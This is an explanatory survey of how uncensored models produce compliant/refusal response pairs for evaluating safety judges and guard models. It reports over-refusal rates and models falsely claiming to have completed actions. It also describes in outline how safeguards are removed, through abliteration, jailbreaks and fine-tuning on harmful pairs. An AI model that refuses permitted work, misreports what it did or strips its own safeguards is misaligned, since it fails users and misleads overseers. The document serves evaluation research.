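# Silver-standard response pairs from uncensored models in safety evaluation, and the limits of their validity

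## What a silver-standard response pair is and why evaluators need one

A silver-standard response pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one that does what the prompt asks and one that declines or does less, with labels used in place of human judgements. The labels come from another model, a rule, or how the answers were produced. For example, an answer from a model that was told to comply is labelled "compliant". Researchers who study the safety of large language models use these pairs mostly to check their measurement tools. Before they can use a program to report that a new model complied with 4% of harmful requests, they have to show that the program detects compliance when it occurs.

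Two kinds of program do most of this measuring. A judge is a general language model with a prompt that tells it to label or score responses. A guard model is a classifier trained to flag harmful prompts or harmful responses. Testing either one requires examples of both refusals and compliant answers. Compliant answers are scarce because developers train most public models to decline or redirect harmful requests, and these safety-trained models rarely comply. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes an attempt to mix answered requests into a pool of refused ones. In 14 of 15 models, at least 95% of the harmful examples were still refusals, because the models answer almost nothing in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. *RewardBench* (2024) faced the same shortage earlier and includes some handwritten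 compliant answers for cases where no model in its set supplied one.

Compliant responses to unsafe requests are scarcer in some categories than in others. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, and 27 of the models fulfilled between 20% and 50% of them. Most of the models gave legal advice freely, but the average fulfilment rate for harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children was only 9% to 11%. A dataset builder who relies on models that sometimes comply will therefore collect plenty of unqualified legal advice and few of the answers that are most important for a judge to catch. Builders usually get around this by having an uncensored model write the compliant response in each pair. An uncensored model is one whose tendency to refuse was removed, reduced or never trained in.

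### One request, three answers

Suppose a user who was not ill asks for a doctor's note saying he had flu on Monday, to give to his employer. A full answer is a complete letter with a date, a diagnosis, a period of absence and a doctor's name. In a partial answer, the model declines to supply a doctor's name but lists what such letters usually contain. In a refusal, the model declines the request and may suggest asking for a day of leave. The full answer forms a response pair with either of the other two, because the second answer in a pair only has to comply less than the first.

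Each answer raises separate questions of compliance, refusal and harmfulness. Compliance is the degree to which a response delivers what the prompt asked for, whether or not that is harmful. Refusal means withholding all or a substantial part of the requested content. Harmfulness is whether the content could help cause harm, in this case a small deception of an employer.

Earlier datasets defined compliance and refusal differently. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse harmless questions because they contain alarming words. It counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". Replies that say the model will not answer, or that only offer an alternative, are full refusals, and any mixture of compliance and refusal is a partial refusal. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it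 provides "substantial content" that directly assists with the unsafe instruction, even when it opens with an apology or an ethical warning, and count everything else as refusal. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) labels 4.2 million examples from a training corpus by whether the response withheld the requested content, for whatever reason, so a wrong or poor answer still counts as compliance.

Applied to the sick note, these definitions disagree about the awkward cases:

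| Answer to the sick-note request | Röttger and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Glass and Miron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write the note, then lists what such notes contain | partial refusal | fulfilment, if the list is substantial help | unclear: a partial attempt complies, but withholding a substantial part is refusal |
| "Sure, here is your note", and nothing more | no clear fit | refusal | noncompliance |
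| "I can't help with this", then the complete note | partial refusal | fulfilment | compliance |

Partial answers also cause trouble in practice. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) first used an existing refusal judge, which wrongly flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information about the topic. The researchers then rewrote the judge's instructions so that it no longer counted such replies as refusals.

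### Where the three concepts come apart

Compliance can be harmless. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An explanation complies fully and endangers nobody. Compliance with a harmful request can also be harmless if the answer is bad enough. A sick note signed by a vet and dated next year is full compliance under the *XSTEST* definition because it is a direct attempt, but no employer would accept it. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the prompt, and useful for reaching the prompt's goal. One such passage is enough, since a user who wants the letter can ignore the lecture around it.

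A model might mistake the same Python question for a request about violence and refuse to answer. Its refusal would be as harmless as the correct explanation, so a classifier that looks only for harm would mark both as safe. Rao and colleagues tested how well such a classifier detects refusals. Llama-Guard2, an open guard model, scored 90.8 out of 100 at detecting harmful responses (on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms). When they treated its "safe" verdicts as refusals, it scored 64.1 at detecting refusals, compared with 98.1 for GPT-4 with a suitable prompt. Llama-Guard2 did better on harmful prompts alone, at 85.0, because a safe reply to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal.

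A model that refuses more also does not necessarily give harmful help less often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports over-refusal rates of 40.7% for Airavata-7B and 5.6% for Baichuan2-7B on one set of prompts, but similar harmful-compliance rates of 11.7% and 13.5%. Zhao and Huang (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a related separation inside models, between refusal and the perceived harmfulness of the request rather than the reply. Shifting a model's internal state in one direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting it in another tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model treated the instructions as harmful.

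A refusal may also do damage that content labels don't capture. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to assist with harm from refusing to engage with a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. An evaluator labeling content for harmfulness would pass a curt refusal to that person because it contains nothing dangerous, even though it may fail them badly.

A partial answer scores as both compliance and refusal to some degree, whereas the full letter and a flat no each score as only one. Some replies deliver nothing that was requested but would not ordinarily be called refusals, such as a get-well card in place of the sick note. Xie and colleagues count these as refusals too, which affects their figures. When they encoded requests in ciphers, most models replied with nonsense, so the drop in fulfilment partly reflects failure to decipher the requests.

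Current judge prompts handle these distinctions inconsistently. One in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses a single yes/no question, where "yes" requires harmful or actionable help that fulfils the request, and "no" covers refusing, redirecting and staying too vague. The verdict combines compliance and harmfulness, so a "no" does not show which was missing. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* uses three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asks about refusal and unsafe compliance separately, so a response can be both or neither. When the request phrase was in Spanish and the harmful content in Chinese, 84.7% of responses were refusals and 11.6% were unsafe, so at least 3.7% were neither. Separate questions require more judge calls, but they let evaluators identify these responses.

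### Gold and silver labels

A gold label is one that human annotators chose, usually by majority vote or by discussing their disagreements. Rao and colleagues had three annotators label each item in their test set and dropped items on which no two agreed. Röttger and colleagues collected two annotations per prompt and discussed every disagreement. Gold labels are slow and expensive to produce, and someone has to read all of this material.

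A silver label is a substitute for a hand-made gold label, supplied by a model, a rule or the production process. The term comes from biomedical text mining. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, van Mulligen and colleagues (2010) wanted a cheaper approximation to a gold standard, so they ran four groups' automatic taggers over 150,000 abstracts and kept an annotation where at least two taggers agreed. Safety evaluation uses a similar approach, but its labels are often less well supported. The biomedical corpus contained real text labelled by several independent taggers, whereas the text in a response pair is machine-made and its label may rest on a single fact about its origin.

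A silver-standard label comes from the instruction given to the model. Someone tells a model to write a sick note and labels the response "compliant", or tells it to decline and labels the response "refusal". If the model told to comply instead produces a blank template and a paragraph on honesty, the label stays "compliant" until somebody checks. "Silver" describes how a label originated, whether or not a dataset's builders use the word, and one dataset can contain both silver and checked labels.

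### What the pairs are for

The most direct use of a pair is to test a judge, which should score the finished sick note higher for compliance than the refusal. Pairs are a harder test when the second answer is less obviously non-compliant. Yang and colleagues found that the prompted judges they tested separated harmful answers from refusals well. But one judge gave empty affirmations ("Sure, here is a guide", with no guide) an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had been prompted to treat them as safe. A test built only from refusals and full answers would have missed this.

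Guard models need pairs for training as well as testing. Rao and colleagues matched refusals with compliant answers to the same prompts, so that a model could not infer the label from a prompt's topic.

Testing reward models is a third use for response pairs. A reward model scores answers during training, and developers use the scores to push a language model towards the preferred kind. *RewardBench* checks whether the reward model gives the right answer in each pair the higher score. The right answer is the refusal on 154 unsafe prompts from *XSTEST* and the compliant answer on 250 safe ones. A reward model that scores refusals higher regardless of the prompt therefore passes the unsafe prompts and fails the safe ones.

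Some compliant answers serve only as references. Older text-comparison measures such as ROUGE need them because they count how many words a response shares with a reference. Yang and colleagues took their references from an existing human-annotated dataset where they could and had Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored write the rest. A mistake in a reference differs from a mistake in a test item because the measure compares every response to that prompt with the reference.

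### Agreement beyond chance

Whether a silver label can replace a gold one depends on how often the two agree, and the raw percentage misleads when one label is rare. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

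Two raters who each call 90% of responses safe would agree on 82% of them by chance, because both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In a hundred responses, each rater would flag ten as unsafe, but both would flag only five of the same responses. If each rater had called half the responses safe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

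Real evaluations produce more extreme cases. Zhou and colleagues used two judges to evaluate the responses of GPT-5.4-mini, which refused nearly everything. The judges agreed 99.2% of the time on whether a response was unsafe compliance, but their kappa was 0.081. Out of 2,691 responses, one judge flagged 5 and the other flagged 19, and they both flagged only one of the same responses.

Compliant examples are also useful because a test set drawn from a safety-trained model is nearly all refusals, so two judges can agree on almost every item while rarely agreeing on which responses are compliant. A set of pairs is balanced by design, but its kappa will not carry over to a setting where one class is rare. Glass and Miron report raw agreement and kappa for the labels on which all five passes of their judge agreed. On a sample that deliberately over-represented noncompliance, these labels matched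 human ones 92.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.840. When the sample was reweighted to the proportions of the full corpus, agreement rose to 97.2% and kappa fell to 0.439.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by comparing the average agreement between pairs of raters with the agreement expected by chance from the overall label frequencies. It also indicates how reliable the gold labels are. Röttger and colleagues report values from 0.89 to 0.97 for their compliance and refusal classes. The three annotators per item in *WildGuard* reached 0.72 on refusal and only 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. Two annotators working for Zhou and colleagues, however, agreed slightly more on unsafe compliance (Cohen's kappa of 0.963) than on refusal (0.946). They judged whether the response supplied operationally useful content for one stated behaviour, and that narrower question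 may account for much of the difference between the two studies.

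## The models that write the compliant responses

A dataset builder who gets compliant responses from an uncensored model assumes that the model will answer. A builder who also labels those responses harmful assumes that they are good enough to help someone do harm. Both assumptions need to be checked, and how far each holds depends on how the model came to be uncensored.

### Kinds of uncensored model

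Many of the best-known uncensored models come from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023 Eric Hartford, an independent developer, released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored after deleting the refusals from its training conversations. Some of Yang and colleagues' reference answers come from this model. Hartford's later Dolphin series takes a similar approach, and both *RewardBench* and WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, used Dolphin models. This kind of training need not include any harmful answers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, distinguishes it from fine-tuning on toxic data, where the examples themselves contain harmful content.

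Other uncensored models are edited versions of safety-trained ones. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one pattern of internal activity, and suppressing this pattern produces a model that answers most requests. Hobbyists call these models "abliterated". The edit needs no new training, so the model should otherwise stay close to the original.

AI developers also have internal "helpful-only" models, which they trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse harmful ones. They use these to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. A helpful-only version of a leading model would probably write the most competent compliant responses, but outside researchers rarely have access to one. Most public datasets therefore rely on models that anyone can download.

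A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. It hasn't been trained to refuse requests or to answer them. Given the sick-note request from the previous section, it might write the letter or continue with more requests of the same sort. Lin and colleagues count base models as uncensored, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads.

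These categories overlap in practice because people merge, compress and copy models, often without documenting what they did. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also accidentally undo its safety training. To work around the poor documentation, Lin and colleagues started from 1,218 models known to be uncensored, linked 17,104 models to their parents and training data, and inferred from these links that 11,598 were uncensored. All 84 models in a random check were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below 4%. But a model counted as uncensored if it was merely capable of producing harmful content, and a dataset builder needs one that does so on nearly every prompt.

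### Non-refusal is not harmfulness

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, measured how often edited models still refuse. He made 42 modified versions of ten open models and sent each version 972 harmful prompts. WildGuard, used as an automatic judge, labelled 31.5% of the responses as refusals. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.6% to 90.1%. The highest rate came from a failed edit of Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before editing.

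Young limited how far each edit could change a model's behaviour on harmless prompts, which probably left more refusals in place. Eight public releases by other people refused only 6.4% of the same prompts on average. A builder can't infer the refusal rate from the name of the method, because when Young repeated ten of the edits with a different random seed, the rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in one case by 25.2.

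WildGuard counted 32.3% of the responses from the 32 larger modified models as refusals. The HarmBench classifier, which labels harmful compliance, marked 75.1% of the rest as harmful, so about half of all the responses (0.677 × 0.751 = 0.51) were labelled harmful. A builder who sent the same prompts to these models and recorded every response as harmful would be wrong about half the time by this measure. Choosing the most compliant model would remove many of the refusals, but some of the remaining answers would still be harmless.

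Some of these harmless answers may be unusable, like the sick note signed by a vet. Others may have been cut short, since 65.8% of the non-refused responses from the 42 models stopped at a limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The limit probably explains only a little of the shortfall, because when Young had the classifier read the first 256 tokens alone, the share of responses it labelled harmful fell by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

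Classifier error may also explain some of the missing quarter. Young did not have a human check the responses, so the figures don't distinguish harmless answers from harmful ones that the classifier missed.

A model's willingness to comply can also change without a similar change in its competence. In an earlier experiment that Young reviews, suppressing refusal raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. He also describes a defence that trains a model to give falsified answers to most hazardous questions instead of trying to prevent the removal of its refusals. If developers adopted this defence, an abliterated version of their model could write fluent, compliant responses that were wrong by design, and a builder without expert knowledge would have trouble noticing the errors.

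### The cost to general ability

Researchers usually check for damage by running ordinary benchmarks before and after the change. Young used five, covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The average change for the 42 modified models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, so most edits did little damage.

Averages can hide larger losses on one kind of task. An edited version of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on a programming benchmark. In a separate set of control experiments, Gemma-4-31B lost 53.0 points on another programming test after one edit. A builder who wants compliant answers to requests for malicious code would need to know about such losses, which a test of general knowledge would not reveal.

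Benchmarks like these consist of harmless questions that the original model would also have answered, so they don't show whether a model gives equally good answers to the questions it used to refuse. Testing that directly is difficult because it requires knowing whether a harmful answer is correct and how well the same model would have answered if it had never learnt to refuse.

### The Jailbreak Tax

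In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school mathematics problems and some harder competition problems, and recorded how many the original model got right. They then made the model refuse the whole subject, either by instructing it to or by fine-tuning it on refusals. When instructed to refuse, LLaMA 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics problems. Finally, they applied eight kinds of jailbreak, which are techniques for getting a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse, and marked the answers.

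They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. Suppose a model originally solved 90 problems out of 100, and after a jailbreak it answers 80 and gets 36 right. Its accuracy on answered questions is 45%, so the tax is (90 − 45) / 90, or 50%. The 20 problems it still refuses don't enter the calculation, because refusals measure how often the jailbreak works rather than how good the answers are.

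One objection to this design is that refusals added for an experiment may differ from those a developer trained into a model. The researchers included a version that relies on a model's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects while keeping the answers the same, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Strange wording could also make a problem harder, so they wrote versions about unicorns and other unlikely but harmless things. They kept an alarming version only if the model solved its harmless counterpart.

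Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while the worst removed 92% of the original accuracy on mathematics. At that rate, a model that used to solve 90 problems in 100 would solve about seven. This tax could differ widely even between jailbreaks that got past the refusals about equally often. Because the best jailbreaks reduced accuracy so little, Nikolić and colleagues conclude that teaching the model to refuse had done little damage to its abilities, and that most of the loss came from the jailbreak.

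Earlier evidence was mixed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks lowered scores on general-knowledge questions, whereas AgentHarm found little loss on multi-step tasks. The AgentHarm result covered only one jailbreak, so the two findings are compatible if the loss depends on the jailbreak used.

The 92% figure applies most directly to builders who jailbreak a safety-trained model to get their compliant responses. It does not estimate what uncensored models lose, because most of the jailbreaks changed the prompt, while an uncensored model answers the request as written. For other builders, the figure is evidence that an answer can comply in form and still be wrong. Such an error is easy to find on a mathematics problem with an answer key, but a judge reading a confident wrong answer about a hazardous subject may have nothing to compare it with.

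### Models made unsafe in different ways

Which uncensored model a builder chooses matters only if the models behave differently. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested whether they do by making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B unsafe in three ways. They fine-tuned one version of each on harmful answers, trained another with rewards for harmful answers, and suppressed the refusal signal in a third. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5, and all three versions of both models scored close to 5.

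Their general abilities differed much more. The table gives scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Version | Qwen, ARC-Challenge | Qwen, HellaSwag | Llama, ARC-Challenge | Llama, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.5 | 65.7 | 51.8 | 71.7 |
| Rewarded for harmful answers | 47.4 | 71.7 | 48.6 | 65.4 |
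| Refusal signal suppressed | 45.2 | 65.3 | 52.2 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful answers | 37.6 | 57.4 | 32.5 | 49.5 |

Suppressing the refusal signal barely changed the scores, which agrees with most of Young's results. Fine-tuning on harmful answers did the most damage, lowering Llama's HellaSwag score by 22.2 points. That result may not apply to Dolphin or Wizard-Vicuna, since the main comparison used only 64 harmful training examples and those models were trained on much larger and more ordinary datasets.

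The versions also differed in whether they still recognised harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj asked each one whether a request broke safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The versions trained with rewards answered much as the originals did, but complied when given the same requests directly. The fine-tuned versions had largely lost the ability to make these judgements. This fits Zhao and Huang's finding, described earlier, that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

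The researchers then told the models to reflect on safety before answering. The reward-trained Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00, while the fine-tuned Qwen's fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the fine-tuned models don't respond to such reminders, but their Llama results don't support this. The reward-trained Llama's score fell from 5.00 to 2.70, and the fine-tuned Llama's fell slightly more, from 4.9 to 2.5. A system prompt that happens to mention safety may therefore bring back the refusals that a dataset builder chose an uncensored model to avoid.

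The reward-trained models also claimed to have completed actions they couldn't carry out, and they invented details about things that don't exist. If asked for the sick note, such a model might reply that it has already emailed the letter to the employer. A judge could easily score that as full compliance, even though the user has received nothing. Additional training greatly reduced these false claims but didn't make the models safe again, so a builder can't assume that a harmful model will also be dishonest, or that an honest one will refuse.

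### The safety gap and model size

A small uncensored model may be perfectly willing to answer a question that it doesn't understand. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how this changes with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate those capabilities with a simple product:

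effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

In tests of Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Guessing would score 25%. Removing the models' safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from typically under 5% to as much as 95%.

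The gap therefore widens as models get larger. Before removal, the product was below 0.05 for every model except the 70-billion-parameter one, which already complied more often. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time after removal, their products would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen-2.5 family.

The uncensored models in published datasets are often small. Wizard-Vicuna, for example, has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest model in this experiment. Testing a judge on a small model's answers shows how the judge handles the kind of harmful answer that a small model writes. A larger model's answers may be more specific and so easier to catch, or subtler and so harder to catch, and the test can't show which.

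The estimate is rough, as its designers acknowledge. The accuracy questions are mostly harmless, whereas the compliance questions are dangerous, so a model may answer the compliance questions less accurately, which would make the estimate too high. The paper describes the compliance questions as newly generated from a list of dangerous topics. FAR.AI's own summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), instead describes the biology questions as reworded items from the accuracy test. That would make the two sets of biology questions more alike, but the estimate still wouldn't show whether a model's open-ended answers were correct.

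The multiple-choice test also failed to detect a loss of quality. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the models' answers to 100 trivia questions, the fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Suppressing the refusal signal left answer quality about the same. Together with the results from Young and from Kabir and Tiganj, these findings suggest that suppressing the refusal signal is less likely to reduce quality than fine-tuning. The comparison excludes the largest model, which the researchers could fine-tune but not edit in this way.

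### Risks of producing and publishing the responses

Uncensored models that write better produce better test material, but that material is also more dangerous to handle. Lin and colleagues found uncensored models producing hateful and violent text, material about self-harm, malicious code and sexual role play, some of it involving children. Annotators who assign gold labels are the first people exposed to text like this and may have to read it for hours. Content moderators, who do similar work, have reported lasting psychological harm. Some of the text may also be illegal to keep, since a number of countries prohibit even written sexual material about children.

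Automatic labels spare annotators this work. Young's study involved no human readers, so every refusal rate in it depends on judges that nobody has checked against human labels on edited models. A builder can reduce annotators' exposure by having them read only a sample, leaving out the worst categories, or limiting the time each person spends on them. However, leaving out those categories removes compliant examples that are already scarce.

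Stored responses are a risk even if nobody reads them. A leak could give usable instructions to somebody who would otherwise have to find a suitable model and get a good answer from it. Harmful answers can also be used as training data. Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, so even a small response set could help somebody make another uncensored model. A list of questions without answers is much less useful for this.

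Researchers have made different choices about which harmful questions and answers to release. Dombrowski and colleagues released their 1,111 questions on biological, chemical and cyber attacks without answers, citing the hazard of the information. They say the ideal test would pair realistic questions with expert answers, but they know of no such dataset and think publishing one could be a serious security risk. Their toolkit does include the small set of harmful requests and compliant answers they used for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues planned to release a set of questions and answers that uncensored models had generated, along with the list of models they had identified.

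Young keeps the responses private but has published most of the modified models. Since the prompts come largely from public collections and the models always output the most likely next token, anyone with the hardware could regenerate much of the text. Withholding responses therefore offers limited protection when the model that wrote them is public. It offers more when the text came from a developer's helpful-only model or was corrected by an expert, because outsiders can't easily reproduce such text.

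Lin and colleagues give some idea of who might look for compliant responses. They found 52 web applications and 229 open-source ones that ran on uncensored models, as well as experienced users on underground forums who taught newcomers how to build substitutes for commercial criminal services. These people already have models that will answer them. For ordinary harmful requests, another few hundred mediocre answers from a 13-billion-parameter model would add little. Accurate answers about weapons could add more, as could anything that spares a non-expert from judging which of several answers is right.

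The case for publishing the responses rests on the weakness of silver labels. If a dataset contains only prompts and labels, other researchers can recalculate how often two judges agree, but they can't find out which one was right. They also can't tell whether an answer marked "compliant" was a complete letter or only a promise to write one. In Young's results, for example, outside researchers would need to read the quarter of non-refused answers that the classifier did not mark as harmful.

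Harmless substitutes can meet part of this need. Nikolić and colleagues were able to release their whole benchmark because the forbidden subject was mostly school mathematics, and a builder could likewise publish every pair about sick notes. Anyone can use such data to check whether an answer is complete and correct, but not whether a judge recognises dangerous chemistry. For dangerous material, the most defensible arrangement is to publish the prompts, the labels and the name of the model that wrote each response, and to let vetted researchers read the responses. Checking then depends on who gets access and how quickly, so a builder who does this should also have people outside the project read a sample before release and publish the error rate they find.

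## Building matched pairs of compliance and refusal

A matched pair consists of a compliant answer and a refusal to the same prompt. There are two basic designs for producing one. In the two-model design, an uncensored model answers the prompt and a safety-trained model usually writes the refusal. In the two-instruction design, one model responds to the prompt twice, once instructed to comply and once instructed to refuse.

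### Two models or two instructions

Suppose a builder uses the two-model design for the sick note. GPT-4o declines, and one of the Dolphin models writes the letter. Both models receive the same prompt, but they also differ in vocabulary, formatting habits and ability, and all of these differences correlate with the label. A judge that recognised Dolphin's prose would label every such pair correctly without detecting compliance.

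Using one model for both answers removes most of this problem, but the instructions still differ, and they can affect more than whether the model complies. A model told to refuse a request it would normally answer may echo the wording of the instruction or invent a danger to justify refusing. Its refusal may also be blunter than those safety-trained models write without being told to refuse, which are the ones a judge will evaluate in practice.

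Models also don't always follow the instruction to comply or refuse. A safety-trained model may refuse the worst requests even when told to comply, and an uncensored model may write a sick note even when told to decline. The builder then has to discard the pair or find the missing answer elsewhere, and will lose the most pairs in the categories where the model most often ignores the instruction.

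Using two models gives more natural refusals, while using two instructions gives a cleaner comparison, so neither design is clearly better. The best-known datasets combine both designs.

### Instructing many models

WildGuardMix, which Rao and colleagues built to train and test WildGuard, applies the two-instruction design to eight models. GPT-4 first wrote harmful requests on specific topics within 13 kinds of risk, along with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers then rewrote some prompts of both kinds as jailbreaks, each time combining two to seven tactics collected from real conversations.

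The researchers sent each prompt to OLMo-7B-Instruct, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Dolphin models, built on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They ended the prompt with one of two sentences, which either described the request as "nuanced but not harmful" and asked the model to comply, or described it as "nuanced and potentially harmful" and asked for a refusal. They added the instruction to comply because the models often refused even harmless prompts.

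These sentences change both what the model should do and what it should believe about the request. When the request is harmful, the first sentence is false, and a model that accepts it might answer a milder version of the question. Zhao and Huang's evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately makes this a reasonable worry. A plain "please comply" would have been a cleaner condition, though it might have produced fewer compliant answers.

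The procedure gives each prompt a pool of candidate refusals and compliant answers. Rao and colleagues don't mention requiring both answers in a pair to come from the same model, so a refusal by Llama3-8B-Instruct could be paired with a compliant answer by Dolphin. That would bring back the confound of the two-model design, although less severely, since any of the eight models could in principle write either answer.

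GPT-4 then labelled the open models' responses for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and the researchers recategorised responses that didn't match the intended label. If a model told to write the sick note had lectured on honesty instead, its response would count as a refusal. The final labels therefore come from GPT-4's judgments rather than from the instructions given to the models. This protects the dataset from errors when models don't follow those instructions, but a classifier trained on it will also learn GPT-4's mistakes.

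To find out how common those mistakes were, the researchers collected human labels for 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators' majority vote on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

The final sample contains 17,821 prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant answer, for 35,642 responses in all. If the audit's rates held across the whole sample, GPT-4 and a human majority would disagree about refusal in roughly 1,800 responses and about harm in roughly 6,400. Some of these would be the annotators' errors, but the refusal labels are clearly safer to rely on.

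The pairs cover 10,551 harmful prompts and 7,270 harmless ones. Including both kinds also keeps a classifier from learning that compliance is always harmful.

Simple pairs were not enough. An early classifier made many of its errors on compliant answers that contained caveats or warnings, so the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,167 more refusals and 1,167 more compliant answers of the kinds the classifier had got wrong. Some of these responses complete the harmless tasks in a list and refuse a harmful one. GPT-4 was too likely to refuse to write the versions that also complete the harmful task, so the researchers went back to the other models for those.

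Retraining WildGuard without the synthetic prompts that weren't disguised as jailbreaks, and without their responses, lowered its F1 score for detecting refusals from 88.6 to 84.9. This ablation gives some idea of what the pairs contributed, but it removed prompts and responses together, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of matching them.

For the test set, Rao and colleagues started with 1,725 "prompt-response pairs", each of which is one prompt with one response, not a response pair in the sense used here. The three annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 on refusal, 0.55 on prompt harm and 0.50 on response harm. Only 299 responses, about one in six, count as harmful, so scores for detecting harmful responses depend on a fairly small group of examples that the annotators found hard to agree on.

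As a last check, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the test set and reread the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This is a sensible way to catch careless votes, but it can only move labels towards GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was also one of the systems tested, and the check may have slightly inflated its refusal score, which was the best at 92.4.

Those scores compare tools from 2024 and are now of historical interest, but the classifier is still in use. Young used it to count refusals, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it to label harmful responses, noting that the harmful label also covers replies that only begin to comply or that repeat the request. Any errors in the training labels may therefore still be affecting new results.

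### Selecting pairs by hand

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced RewardBench, assembled 740 safety pairs in five subsets. The recipe depends on the subset:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the refusal or safe answer | Source of the compliant answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | GPT-3.5 | Dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b | refusal |
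| Refusals Offensive | 100 | GPT-3.5 | Dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b | refusal |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | several models | several models, some handwritten | refusal |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | several models, or a stock sentence | several models | compliant answer |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | an earlier dataset | the same dataset | safe answer |

Only the first two subsets follow the two-model design strictly. The researchers first tried Zephyr-β, a chat model, as the source of harmful text, but found it inconsistent and switched to Dolphin. They checked by hand that each Dolphin answer contained dangerous or offensive content. They took the refusals from GPT-3.5 because these were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's.

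For the two XSTest subsets, the researchers read the available responses and picked one that complied and one that refused, at least in part. The responses came from GPT-4, Llama-2-70b-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zephyr and Dolphin. Llama and Mistral were run both with and without a system prompt, so these subsets mix responses from different models and under different instructions.

When no model refused, the researchers inserted "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." They describe this rule under Should Respond and say Should Refuse followed the same design decisions, so the sentence may appear in both. Repeating one sentence creates an obvious shortcut for identifying refusals.

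Missing compliant answers were harder to replace. The researchers wrote some themselves, but they dropped 46 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts because no model, including Dolphin, had complied and they had no feasible way to obtain human-written toxic text. If the models refused the most dangerous requests most often, the remaining pairs are easier to write and cover less serious requests than the original set.

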